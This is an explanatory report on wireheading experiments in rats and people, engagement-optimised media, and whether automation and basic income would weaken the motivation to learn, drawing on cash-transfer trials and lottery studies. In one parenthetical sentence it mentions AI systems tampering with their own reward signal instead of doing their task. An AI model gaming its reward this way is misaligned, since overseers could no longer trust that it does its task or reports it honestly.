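# Wireheading, AI-driven content and the motivation to learn when work is automated and income is guaranteed

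## What are wireheading, engagement optimisation and basic income?

Wireheading is direct stimulation of the brain's reward system, without the activity that the reward evolved to encourage. Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in a 1969 science fiction story, *Death by Ecstasy*. Technology writers now also use the term loosely for media that seem to hold people in a similar way. Some of them predict that if machines do most jobs and everyone receives an income, many people will settle for engineered entertainment and give up the effort of learning. The laboratory work behind the word is older than Niven's story, and popular accounts often describe it incorrectly.

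### The rats and the lever

In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist newly arrived at McGill University, was learning to place electrodes in the brains of rats. He aimed for one rat's midbrain but put the electrode in its forebrain instead, and the rat kept returning to wherever it had been when he switched on the current. Norgren (2015), a former graduate student in Olds's laboratory, calls the discovery "a happy convergence of ineptitude and insight" in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*.

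Olds and Peter Milner then let rats deliver the current to themselves by pressing a lever (Olds and Milner, 1954, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*). The test ran over two days, and the lever worked for a three-hour period and did nothing for a half-hour period, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. Some rats pressed 1,920 times an hour. In Olds's own account, reprinted in Thompson (1999), *James Olds*, the first animal in the box pressed about once every five seconds for half an hour. When Olds cut the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

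How often rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains depended on where the electrode was placed. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) recorded rates from about 200 presses an hour at the front of the forebrain to 7,000 at one site in the midbrain. A rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, enduring more painful shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would endure for food. Yet some sites produced something like satiety. One rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had access to the lever for one hour or all 24.

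Olds and Milner counted the rats' lever presses over a few hours. They did not show rats pressing until they died, as the popular version of the story claims. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) repeat that version in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, writing of the 1954 animals that "they eventually died from exhaustion". Norgren does record that the very first rat died before Olds had finished testing it, but gives no cause. The early result closest to the legend comes from a maze test on a rat that had not eaten for 24 hours. Olds put mash at the end of both arms of the maze and gave the stimulation halfway down one of them. The rat stopped there every time and never went on to the food.

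The self-starvation result came a decade later, from Aryeh Routtenberg, a student of Olds. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, found that some rats that could press for either food or stimulation went without the food. Experimenters in this line of work offered the two rewards together for only a limited period each day, so a rat that spent the period pressing for stimulation stayed hungry until the next one.

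*The self-deprivation phenomenon* (Rossi and Stutz, 1978) gives the clearest evidence of which rats starve themselves and why. Its 16 rats had to earn all their water, and in a later round all their food, in one half-hour session a day. For four days the experimenters then added a second lever that delivered brain stimulation. Eight rats almost entirely stopped pressing for water, and the same eight later neglected food. The other eight went on eating and drinking at a steady rate. Seven of the eight that went without had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a main tract of the reward system, and the eighth had one in a region where its fibres converge. None of the others had an electrode in the bundle. Rossi and Stutz also replayed each rat's own pattern of pulses to it while only the food or water lever worked, and the rats ate and drank as usual. This showed that the rats had neglected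 food because they preferred the stimulation, not because it dulled their hunger.

Later work suggests that the preference for stimulation over food is less general. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, let rats choose between stimulation and sugar pellets, and the rats either preferred the sugar or showed no preference. In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, researchers stimulated the medial forebrain bundle of rats for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within three weeks and then rose. The researchers go too far in presenting this as a refutation of the claim that rats will starve themselves for stimulation, because their rats received the current whatever they did and never had to choose between it and a meal.

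### A human case

The best-known human example of wireheading is a medical accident. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose surgeons had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus to relieve intractable pain. She controlled the strength of the current with a dial. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively. At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to increase the current.

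Portenoy and colleagues concluded that deep brain stimulation can be addictive. Their evidence is one woman in severe pain whose device happened to reach the wrong place, so it doesn't show how common such a response would be. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) mentions a similar report from 2005, about a man. Most important for the wider debate, the woman at times begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, and each time demanded it back after a short break. Economists and psychologists call this a self-control problem, in which a person consumes more of something now than they would choose in advance. The case also does not describe bliss, since over the last two years of the report her compulsive use came with anxiety attacks, a sense of detachment from herself and almost complete inactivity.

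### Wanting and liking

Olds and his contemporaries took the lever pressing as evidence of pleasure, and newspapers were soon writing about "pleasure centres". Neuroscientists have since split reward into liking and wanting. Liking is the pleasure a person gets from obtaining something. Wanting is the pull towards it, which makes a sight or sound grab attention and prompt an approach, as *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* explains. The two usually rise and fall together, which is why it took so long to distinguish them.

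Wanting and liking depend on different brain systems. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, the neuroscientists most closely associated with the distinction, attribute wanting to large, robust systems that involve the chemical messenger dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile ones that do not depend on it (quoted in *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*). Much of the evidence comes from experiments that change dopamine levels. Rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more of it and work harder to get it, but the reactions that researchers read as signs of pleasure do not reliably change, according to the review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*. Results in people are similar. Volunteers who take L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine, do not rate their feelings as more pleasant. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports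 that when amphetamine or L-DOPA sets off a surge of dopamine, the size of the surge poorly predicts how much people say they like the drug, but better predicts how much more of it they say they want.

Wanting and liking differ most in addiction. Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use sensitises the wanting system and leaves liking roughly unchanged. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, also by Robinson and Berridge, says the theory requires only a widening gap between wanting and liking. It finds little evidence that liking usually declines, and rejects many readers' interpretation that addicts must come to enjoy the drug less.

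A person can therefore feel a strong pull towards something that gives them little pleasure. The rats' high rate of pressing shows that they wanted the next pulse, but they may have hardly enjoyed the pulses they got. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an early study of two patients with electrodes, had already found that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Hours spent on a phone are likewise good evidence that a person feels drawn to it, but weaker evidence that they enjoy it.

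### From the electrode to the feed

Engagement optimisation means choosing or producing content to maximise measured behaviour, such as watch time, clicks and return visits. It can therefore succeed whether or not people are later glad they spent the time. In this report, "engineered media" means feeds, games, generated videos and chatbots that companies tune in this way.

The comparison with wireheading is almost as old as the rats. By 1964 the Polish writer Stanisław Lem had connected Olds's animals with cinema, pornography and Disneyland, as an essay in The Conversation recounts. (AI researchers use "wireheading" for a related fault in machines, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its task.)

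Part of the comparison holds up. A reward can become separated from its purpose without a wire in the brain. The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that birds preferred fake eggs that were bigger and spottier than real ones, and neglected their own young for them. He called such exaggerated lures supernormal stimuli. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a carefully designed game can produce intense pleasure without physical intervention in the brain, typically through a numerical score. Speed is another similarity. Rats press the lever less if the pulse is delayed by even a second, and a swipe on a phone brings the next video at once.

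Watching a video is very different from wireheading, though. An electrode in the medial forebrain bundle bypasses the senses, while a video reaches people through sight, hearing and understanding, and can bore them. People also get news, jokes, company and sometimes instruction from a screen, whereas a pulse of current provides only the reward. Rossi and Stutz's rats chose between two levers in a bare box with half an hour to eat, which is a poor model of how a person spends an evening at home. Turchin and Denkenberger, who take the danger more seriously than most, concede that only a few of the millions of people who play computer games come to harm.

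The electrode was weaker than an engineered feed in one respect, because it delivered the same pulse however the rat responded, whereas a feed adapts to the behaviour of the person using it. Measuring how strong a pull that adaptation can produce requires experiments on media rather than on rats with electrodes.

### Reasons to learn

Psychologists distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. Intrinsic motivation is doing something because the activity itself is rewarding, such as studying Italian for pleasure. Extrinsic motivation is doing it for a separate result, such as pay, status or a qualification. Most people who take a course have some of each. Automation raises a worry about learning because, if machines did the work, people would lose one of the main extrinsic reasons to study, the prospect of a better-paid job. Other reasons, such as status and curiosity, would remain.

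### Basic income and the state of automation

The Basic Income Earth Network, a charity that brings together researchers and campaigners, defines a basic income as a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no requirement to work. People therefore receive the payment whether they find a job or never look for one. The definition doesn't set an amount, so a few hundred dollars a month would qualify. That would not free many people from the need to earn, and the argument about passive populations assumes a payment large enough to live on.

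Several heads of AI companies have tied such payments to automation. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei writes that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour on a large scale, governments will probably need to provide "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force". He names universal basic income as one option, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains. Elon Musk expects AI and robotics to make work optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in as little as 10, and says "There will be universal high income."

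Knight reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in a May 2026 interview with *The Atlantic* that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough. He now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", either of which would give citizens an ownership stake in what AI produces. A stake would shift risk to households, because it can gain or lose value while a fixed payment stays the same. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, supports basic income but distrusts some of its new supporters, warning that a guaranteed payment could win public acceptance of disruption while ownership stays in a few hands.

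The optional-work economy that Musk describes is still a forecast, though AI systems can now complete long pieces of skilled work, especially in software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. But a model that can do a task can't necessarily replace the person whose job includes it, and employment has changed much less than AI capabilities.

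The evidence on young workers, who might feel the change first, is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) detected no fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

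## What exactly is the argument, and who makes it?

The fear that people would waste a life free of work is much older than AI. Its best-known version is in the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*. Barring major wars and large population growth, Keynes expected people in the advanced economies to live four to eight times as well within a century. They would share out the remaining work, perhaps fifteen hours a week each, mainly because most of them would still want something to do. Humanity would then face its "permanent problem" of how to use its freedom and fill its leisure. Keynes thought nobody could look forward to this without dread, because people had learned over many generations to strive and not to enjoy. He pointed to the wives of rich men in Britain and America. Wealth had taken away their traditional tasks, and he thought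 they had found nothing to replace them. He expected later generations to manage better.

Aldous Huxley imagined how people might fill their leisure. The citizens of *Brave New World* (1932) still work, but they also take soma, a pleasure drug with no hangover, and go to "feelies", films they can feel as well as see. One of the novel's rulers, Mustapha Mond, explains that the government once gave the whole of Ireland a four-hour day, which only led to unrest and a large rise in soma use. The same government uses electric shocks to teach infants of the lower castes to hate books. Huxley's rulers keep people passive on purpose, whereas those who make the modern argument expect people to choose much the same life freely.

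Arkady and Boris Strugatsky came closer to that in *The Final Circle of Paradise*, a novel published in Russian in 1965. Its characters discover that anyone can turn an ordinary radio into a sleg, a device that produces hallucinations so pleasant and realistic that users don't want to come back and eventually die of exhaustion. Turchin and Denkenberger compare the experience to a lucid dream under the user's control. The Strugatskys also present the user's view through Rimayer, who tells the hero, Zhilin, that he has never lived as intensely as he did that day in the bathtub with the device. Zhilin asks whether Rimayer has then lived his previous forty years in vain.

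### Leventov's forecast about learning

Two recent works give the argument in most detail, one starting from the reasons people learn and the other from addiction. The first is *Will people be motivated to learn difficult disciplines and skills*, which Roman Leventov posted on 20 March 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where AI is a major topic. Leventov, who describes himself as an independent researcher, blogger and philosopher, asked who would take up hard subjects once they no longer led to a job. He was responding to an ABC News interview in which Sam Altman of OpenAI said that individual tutoring was what excited him most about AI. Leventov doubted that many people would use the AI tutors, because learning something difficult takes motivation as well as a good teacher.

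Leventov names four motives for learning: economic, competitive, altruistic and intrinsic. The economic motive rests on fear of losing one's livelihood, and he expects it to collapse before machines have taken every job, since children will see full automation and basic income coming. Much of the competitive motive would go with it. Someone who learns programming to get a well-paid job, partly to attract a partner, loses both reasons when the job disappears. Competition would survive mainly in games such as chess, poker and Counter-Strike, where AI tutors might well produce better players. The altruistic motive fails because, if a superhuman AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people want, a person who wants to do good should leave the thinking to it.

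That leaves intrinsic motivation, which Leventov believes is very rare. He thinks a few people are born with it and others need a long upbringing full of encouragement, almost certainly in a family where someone already has it. He guesses that he is in the top tenth of the population for it, but says he still struggles to read dry books and papers for the knowledge alone. He admits that his four motives follow no scheme from psychology. They also leave out a motive that one commenter added, the wish to be able to do more, which makes nervous people learn to drive and travellers learn languages.

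On this basis, Leventov puts the chance that at least 30% of all people will flourish "by learning and doing other cognitively difficult stuff" at less than 10%. He assumes that AI is aligned and doesn't kill everyone, and that humans do not merge with it. The estimate is an intuition, and he ends it by asking whether anyone knows what sociologists, psychologists, educators and anthropologists think. He doesn't set a date or say how flourishing would be measured. Most seriously, he doesn't estimate how many people flourish this way today. If the share is already below 30%, which seems likely, his forecast could come true without any decline.

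The post is less gloomy than that number suggests. Leventov lists seven directions in which people might put their energy: sport, games of skill, advanced science, manual work that machines have not taken over, spirituality, the appreciation of art and fashion, and frustration or addiction to food, sex, TikTok or games. He writes that a pessimist may think the last will dominate. In the comments, he says that he does not expect people to end up frustrated and bored, and that there is probably nothing wrong with a future of play. He disagrees with Altman's picture of a population that thrives by studying. He argues that learning would decline, but the claim that engineered media would take its place comes from others.

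### The replies

One commenter answered Leventov with the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory of motivation, in which people have basic drives to feel competent and to reduce uncertainty. Learning helps satisfy both. The commenter argued that if machines met everyone's physical needs, people would put more effort into satisfying these drives, and only those who could find no other outlet would become frustrated. Such people exist now, and the commenter thought their number might grow, but that they would not be the majority. Leventov replied that the question was how many people would choose learning in particular. He argued that nobody can safely devote their life to chess or bodybuilding today, because only a tiny minority earn a living from it. If people didn't need to earn, more of them would do these things, since they are often enjoyable from the start and easier to enter than serious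 science.

Both could be right. A drive for competence gives people a reason to do something demanding, which counts against the idea that they would just sit in front of screens. But people can satisfy that drive with chess as well as with chemistry. The drive may even lead them back to screens. *What Will We Do?*, an essay on life after automation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that designers build video games to make players feel competent.

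The same commenter gave the example of mathematics professors, who could earn far more in business but choose not to. The commenter thought the number of people with a professor's command of mathematics might therefore grow once nobody had to think about money. The people most likely to drop out would be those in the middle, such as surgeons, who know enough to practise but not enough to teach or do research. Some of them would go on studying medicine and others would take up surfing. The example shows that money is not the only thing that gets people through a hard subject. But a professor who turns down a larger salary still receives a salary, along with status, students and a chance of discovering something first. The example doesn't show how many people would put in the same years with none of these, and professors are a small and unusual group. Leventov made a similar point to another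 reader, who had written that pay can secure only the bare minimum of effort and that real passion comes from within. He agreed, but said that this described fewer than 5% of people, while Altman was promising tutors for everyone.

In a third reply, a commenter who had once given up on understanding laser gyroscopes because they required so much background knowledge thought that language models would make learning easier and that everyone would then learn more. Leventov answered that most people are probably incapable of learning calculus, however hard they try, and that clever people tend to forget this. He offers no evidence for the claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If most people cannot learn calculus, the prospect of a good salary was never making them learn it, and losing that prospect would change little. The economic motive matters most for people who could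 learn a hard subject but would rather not, and those people might learn it if it were easier.

Some readers were more concerned about responsibility than study. One expected a benevolent AI to hand real responsibility back to people, because most people need to feel that they serve their community. Leventov thought this would be a game, like parents letting children cook dinner knowing that they will burn the pie. He added that people could still do each other small favours and make each other laugh, but could no longer improve the world by thinking hard. Another commenter saw no loss in that, arguing that someone working on a cure for cancer should be pleased to hear that somebody else has found it.

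### Turchin and Denkenberger on addiction and decline

Turchin and Denkenberger start from pleasure and hardly discuss learning. They consider every technology that stimulates the brain's reward system, including new drugs, implants, games and social networks. They treat a person's response to reward as an optimisation problem that AI could solve for each individual, much as Facebook's algorithm learns what will keep someone on the site. The result would be a kind of computer game that adapts its plot, sounds and other cues to the player. They wrote this in 2018, before AI models could generate convincing video or conversation on demand.

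Past addictions did not bring down civilisation, in their view, for two reasons. Some spread slowly enough for societies to respond, by banning a substance or by building a milder form of it into ordinary life, as the French did with wine. Others affected only a small part of the population. Turchin and Denkenberger worry that new kinds of stimulation will arrive too fast for laws and customs to adjust, and they thought an explosion of them possible within 10 to 30 years. To cause a global catastrophe, a "super-drug" would have to work worldwide, over a human lifetime and on a large part of the population. They list the features that would make this possible:

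- it spreads as pure knowledge, or needs only materials that are easy to get;
- it is simple to use;
- it draws users towards ever higher levels of stimulation;
- it gives users a reason to pass it on;
- its long-term effects are not obvious;
- it does not look bad at first glance;
- it overwhelms society's ability to control it;
- it comes with an ideology that justifies it, such as short-term hedonism.

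The features about slow, hidden harm are the most original on the list. A drug that kills quickly frightens people off, and one that harms slowly but visibly gives society time to act. The danger comes from something most people take up before anyone recognises the damage. A video feed fits that description better than heroin does, and it is easy to get and use. It fits other parts of the argument badly. Turchin and Denkenberger's main routes from pleasure to early death are overdose, toxic side effects, self-neglect and dangerous behaviour, and most of their examples come from drugs. People can't overdose on videos as they do on opioids. Self-neglect could carry over to media, and so could falling birth rates, which they name as another path to decline.

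They link their argument to basic income in a single paragraph. They expect a future in which many unemployed people live on a basic income or welfare, have less to occupy them and turn to inexpensive pleasures. They write that such people now spend their time on hobbies, sport, television, the internet, computer games and drinking, and may later add newly legalised drugs. They cite no study of how people without jobs spend their time. Their list also groups sport and hobbies with drinking, and if a football match counts as reward stimulation, more reward stimulation is not a sign of decline.

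Even so, Turchin and Denkenberger consider it very unlikely that stimulation technology alone would cause human extinction. They find it hard to imagine everyone doing the same thing at the same time, and most people who could obtain opiates have no interest in starting. Variety also protects people, because someone who moves between many different pleasures lives something close to an ordinary life. Over the long run, natural selection would favour those who resist. Turchin and Denkenberger's only question is whether humanity would have enough time to adapt. They think mass addiction could still help cause a society's collapse, which might in turn lead to extinction. They also later correct the popular version of the rat story with which they began.

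When Turchin posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called the fear of a wireheading disaster "pretty absurd". The commenter argued that most people who are offered heroin refuse it, mainly because they think it is dangerous, and that even more would refuse a more harmful form of wireheading. The commenter added that finer control over the brain should bring fewer side effects, and that a machine, unlike a drug already in the blood, can be switched off at the first sign of trouble. This is a good reply about drugs and electrodes, but it works less well for media, because few people see an evening of videos as dangerous.

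### The argument in six premises

Put together, these writings yield an argument with six premises:

1. Work stops paying. Machines do nearly everything that people now do for a wage, so skill no longer earns an income.
2. Income no longer depends on effort. Everyone receives enough to live on.
3. Too few people learn for its own sake. Without the prospect of a job, only a small minority take up difficult subjects.
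4. Engineered media win the free hours. They attract people more strongly than study does, and also more strongly than sport, friends, crafts or chess.
5. What wins the hours does not serve the person. People get less from it than from what it displaced, or would not choose it on reflection.
6. The losses compound. People who stop learning find it harder to start again, and their children learn less in turn.

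The conclusion is that many people will devote their lives to entertainment designed to hold their attention, and that this will leave them worse off and less self-directed.

None of these writers defends every step of the argument. Leventov argues that learning will decline but rejects the pessimistic conclusion. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that stimulation will grow stronger and more available, but they say little about why people learn and mostly assume the harm from the history of drugs. *What Will We Do?*, whose author runs an educational organisation built on Socratic dialogue, more directly defends the claim that engineered media fail the people who use them. It argues that a game can make a player feel skilled and connected to others, but nothing outside the game depends on the result, so the player gets the feeling of a meaningful life without having one. The essay is a response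 to the philosopher John Danaher, who thinks a life of games could be a very good one.

The losses could compound in two ways. The first is through the labour market. Flood, in *AI and Intrinsic Motivation to Learn*, fears that poorly skilled graduates will lead employers to rely more on AI, reducing the demand for skilled graduates and giving the next students less reason to study. This can happen only while employers still want some skilled people, so it would end with full automation. The second is through families and schools, and could continue after that. *What Will We Do?* claims that people form a taste for reading, art and civic life early or not at all, and Leventov thinks that children pick up a love of learning from parents who already have it. If both are right, a generation that gives up studying would raise children who are even less inclined to start.

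The argument starts from a world where paid work has ended and income is guaranteed, but a person can doubt that either will happen and still accept the reasoning. The conclusion does require two other claims. The first is that too few people learn for the sake of learning. If enough did, the loss of wages would remove only one of several reasons to study. The second is that people will spend their free time on engineered media. Dropping that claim leaves only Leventov's own forecast, in which people study less but play more chess and football, and few would call such people passive.

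The claim that the winning media do not serve people is equally necessary, because without it there is only a change in taste and no reason to regret it. This claim is also the hardest to settle by counting hours, since a person can spend every evening on something and either be glad of it or wish they had done something else. One generation could be worse off even if the next recovered, so the argument needs the damage to compound only for its larger prediction that civilisation will decline.

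Guaranteed income and automated work affect learning differently. A basic income alone does not remove the financial reward for learning a skill, because a better-paid job still leaves people richer. It only makes being without a job less frightening. The reward disappears when no employer will pay for the skill, whether or not the government provides a basic income. Without that income, however, people would be too worried about money to enjoy much entertainment. Cash trials and lottery wins therefore provide evidence about how a secure income affects people while work still pays, and retirement is closer to a life in which learning no longer leads to a wage.

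## What do people do, and how do they fare, when they have an income without needing to work?

From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations in Texas and Illinois made unconditional payments of $1,000 a month to 1,000 people and $50 a month to another 2,000. OpenResearch, which ran the study, tracked both groups through surveys, phone diaries and official records. The trial is the most detailed American evidence on what people do with a secure income. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty line. Their household income averaged about $29,900 a year before the trial, so $1,000 a month raised it by 40%.

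*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the main results, which were revised in January 2026. The researchers promised "$50 or more" a month in the invitation letters, started every participant on $50, and then randomly chose who would get $1,000. The comparison is unusually reliable because this made the two groups alike at the start, and 96% of participants still answered the main survey after two and a half years.

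### Work and free time in the OpenResearch trial

People who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, which averaged 30 hours. The difference was 1.4 hours in the phone diaries. Recipients were also 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job, on a measure that combines surveys with state payroll records. The difference was 2.3 points in the surveys alone and 6.6 in the records alone, possibly because the records miss some contract and gig work. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. Households earned about 28 cents less for each dollar they received.

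Most of the reduction came from people staying out of work for longer, and little came from employed people working shorter weeks. The average spell without a job lasted 8.6 months among recipients, compared with 7.8 in the control group. The gap between the groups widened during the trial and may have begun to close near the end, when recipients searched more for work. Recipients as a group still went back to work as the pandemic eased, but slightly more slowly than the control group. Employment rose from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the control group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*.

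The diaries show what they did with the extra time. Participants earned $5 for each 24-hour diary they filled in on a phone app, in 15-minute blocks, for a random weekday and a random weekend day. Leisure grew more than any other use of time, but only when social and solitary leisure are combined. The rise in social leisure alone was borderline significant, and was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The rise in solitary leisure was not significant. Time with friends, family and children hardly changed, and the only difference in whom participants spent time with that stood out, before the same correction, was less time with the boss.

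The diary results do not show how much of the leisure time involved a screen. They count television as leisure but have no category for screens, so an evening of videos probably counts the same as an evening with a novel. Separate survey questions covered entertainment, hobbies, reading and education individually, and none of these changed significantly.

Many social scientists expected far more leisure than this. Vivalt and colleagues asked users of a forecasting website to predict the results for the final year. The median forecasts were 4.7 extra hours a week of social leisure and 2.9 of solitary leisure, but the actual increases were 0.8 and 0.5 hours. The forecasters also expected college enrolment to rise by 3.5 percentage points, and it rose by 0.2.

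The payments did little for learning in general. National college records show no significant effect on degrees, and the diaries rule out even a small increase in time spent on self-improvement. Participants in their twenties completed slightly more education than the control group and older ones slightly less, but both differences could be due to chance. But OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* found that, in the final year, recipients were 14% more likely to report having pursued education or job training. Both results can be true, because college records leave out short courses and training at work. The records are better evidence than people's own reports, though three years is a short time to start and finish a degree.

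Recipients also did not turn to the easy pleasures that Turchin and Denkenberger expect of people on a basic income. They reported 20% less drinking that interfered with their responsibilities than the control group did, and there is some evidence that they came to see work as more important. OpenResearch also interviewed 156 participants several times and found that their experiences varied widely. Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week, took a break in which he mostly played a game. Nathan halved his 50-hour week to be with his four-year-old son, and they went fishing, fixed cars and played Pokémon Go. Tara used the money to get through a year of job training and then got a full-time job at a multinational company. Of these three, only Shawn resembles the people Turchin and Denkenberger describe, and he took his break because he sensed that work would soon overwhelm him.

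The payments made people happier, but only for a year. In the first year, recipients scored higher than the control group on life satisfaction, satisfaction with things like health and living standards, and the balance of good and bad feelings. In the second year the gain was smaller and no longer statistically significant. By the end, recipients scored slightly lower than the control group, but the difference could have been due to chance. Vivalt and colleagues think people got used to the money. Worry about the payments ending is a less likely cause, since the gain had faded when at least a year of payments remained. The pandemic may explain some of the pattern, because an extra $1,000 was probably worth more to people when many had lost work.

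Vivalt and colleagues also argue that recipients must value free time highly, because they gave up earnings to get it. The happiness scores neither confirm nor refute this, and an extra hour and a half of free time a week is too little to show how a person would feel with forty extra hours.

### Other cash trials

Smaller American payments have mostly had no detectable effect on work. Vivalt and colleagues cite two programmes that did not change employment: one in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for less than a year, and Baby's First Years, which gave low-income mothers $333 a month for several years.

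Two European trials found no reduction in work. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found a job. In the second year they worked about six days more than the control group, although a change to the rules for other unemployed people made the comparison less reliable. Recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group, but fewer than a third of recipients answered the survey. In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. They kept working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group, and reported higher life satisfaction. With so few recipients, the researchers could easily have missed a reduction as small as the American one.

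In poorer countries, cash payments seem to increase work. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash*, quotes the abstract of an analysis that pools 115 studies of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries. On average, the payments raised labour supply, income, psychological wellbeing and school enrolment. A farmer who could not previously afford tools or livestock can use a grant to earn more, but this has little bearing on people whose skills no employer wants.

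Debates about basic income also often draw on older experiments in the United States and Canada. Early analyses suggested that guaranteed income broke up marriages, but the OpenResearch trial did not find this. Many of the older schemes reduced the payment as a person earned more, which discouraged work in a way that a basic income would not. *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a re-analysis of the experiments with newly digitised records overturns the conventional wisdom about working hours, divorce and happiness.

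### Lottery winners

A lottery prize can free someone from work for life, which no trial has done. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on lottery winners and several other groups who do not work or do not need to. Its four authors all work at Google DeepMind, and they chose the studies by judgement rather than by a fixed search protocol. In the studies it cites, between 85% and 89% of American and Swedish winners kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one American study, where the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average.

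Lottery winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or their job was psychologically rewarding, and older winners were more likely to retire. Many used the money to make work more flexible. Some Swedes took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours. Over a lifetime, winners spend about 11% of their unearned income on extra leisure. The figure of 85% to 89% counts anyone who still had a job, so it understates how much changed.

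Vivalt and colleagues point out that lottery players tend to have higher incomes and be more willing to take risks than the people a guaranteed income would mainly help. They also cite a study in which winners' wellbeing improved permanently, while that of the OpenResearch recipients did not. A permanent fortune may do more for a person than three years of modest payments.

Lottery wins are weaker evidence about learning, because the winners had trained for a job and settled into it before they won. Their choices show that many people like to keep work they know, but they don't show that an 18-year-old with the same money would have begun the training.

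### Video games and young men's work

Cash trials measure what money does while entertainment stays the same. In a 2017 working paper, *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, the economists Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst instead examined whether better entertainment draws people out of work. American men aged 21 to 30 had reduced their working hours more than older men since 2000, and from 2004 they moved much of their free time into video games and other recreational computing.

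"Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men" calls gaming a "leisure luxury" for young men, meaning that it takes up a larger share of any free time they gain than of the free time they already had. The paper estimates how much more young men would play just because they had more free hours, and attributes the rest of the increase to better games and computers. It calculates that these improvements would reduce working hours by 1.5% to 3%, which would account for 38% to 79% of the extra decline among young men compared with older ones. The reduction is roughly 35 to 70 minutes in a 40-hour week, similar to the effect of receiving $1,000 a month. The paper also notes that young men's reported happiness rose over the period.

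This estimate comes from a model because no experiment gave better games to some men and not others. Men who lost work for another reason would also have played more, and if their tastes or their friends' habits changed too, the method would overstate the effect of the games. The economists Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney, reviewing the fall in American employment since 1999, attribute most of it to weaker demand for workers, especially because of Chinese imports and industrial robots. Even so, the paper on games is the most direct evidence that entertainment can draw people away from paid work. The effect it finds is modest, but it comes from a period when people could still earn a wage by working.

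### What unemployed people lose

People who lose a job against their will usually do badly. Researchers learn most from factory closures, because these put people out of work regardless of their health or character. Chan and colleagues report that workers' life satisfaction and mental health fall by more than the lost income can explain, and fall further the longer they are without a job. Even in Denmark, which has a generous welfare system, workers who lost their jobs in plant closures had a death rate 79% higher in the year of the closure and 11% higher 20 years later. The causes of the extra deaths included suicide, traffic accidents and alcohol-related disease.

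Some studies find that unemployed people feel about as good from hour to hour as people with jobs, even though they are much less satisfied with their lives. Many people do not enjoy working, and someone without a job has more time for things they do enjoy. A person could presumably also enjoy AI-driven content every evening and still be dissatisfied with a life spent that way.

The psychologist Marie Jahoda traced the harm of unemployment to the loss of what she called the latent benefits of work, which are the things a job provides besides pay: time structure, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and a collective purpose. David Fryer, another psychologist, thought the money mattered more, because financial strain leaves people unable to plan ahead or act for themselves. A sufficient basic income would prevent most of the damage if Fryer is right, but would leave much of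 it in place if Jahoda is.

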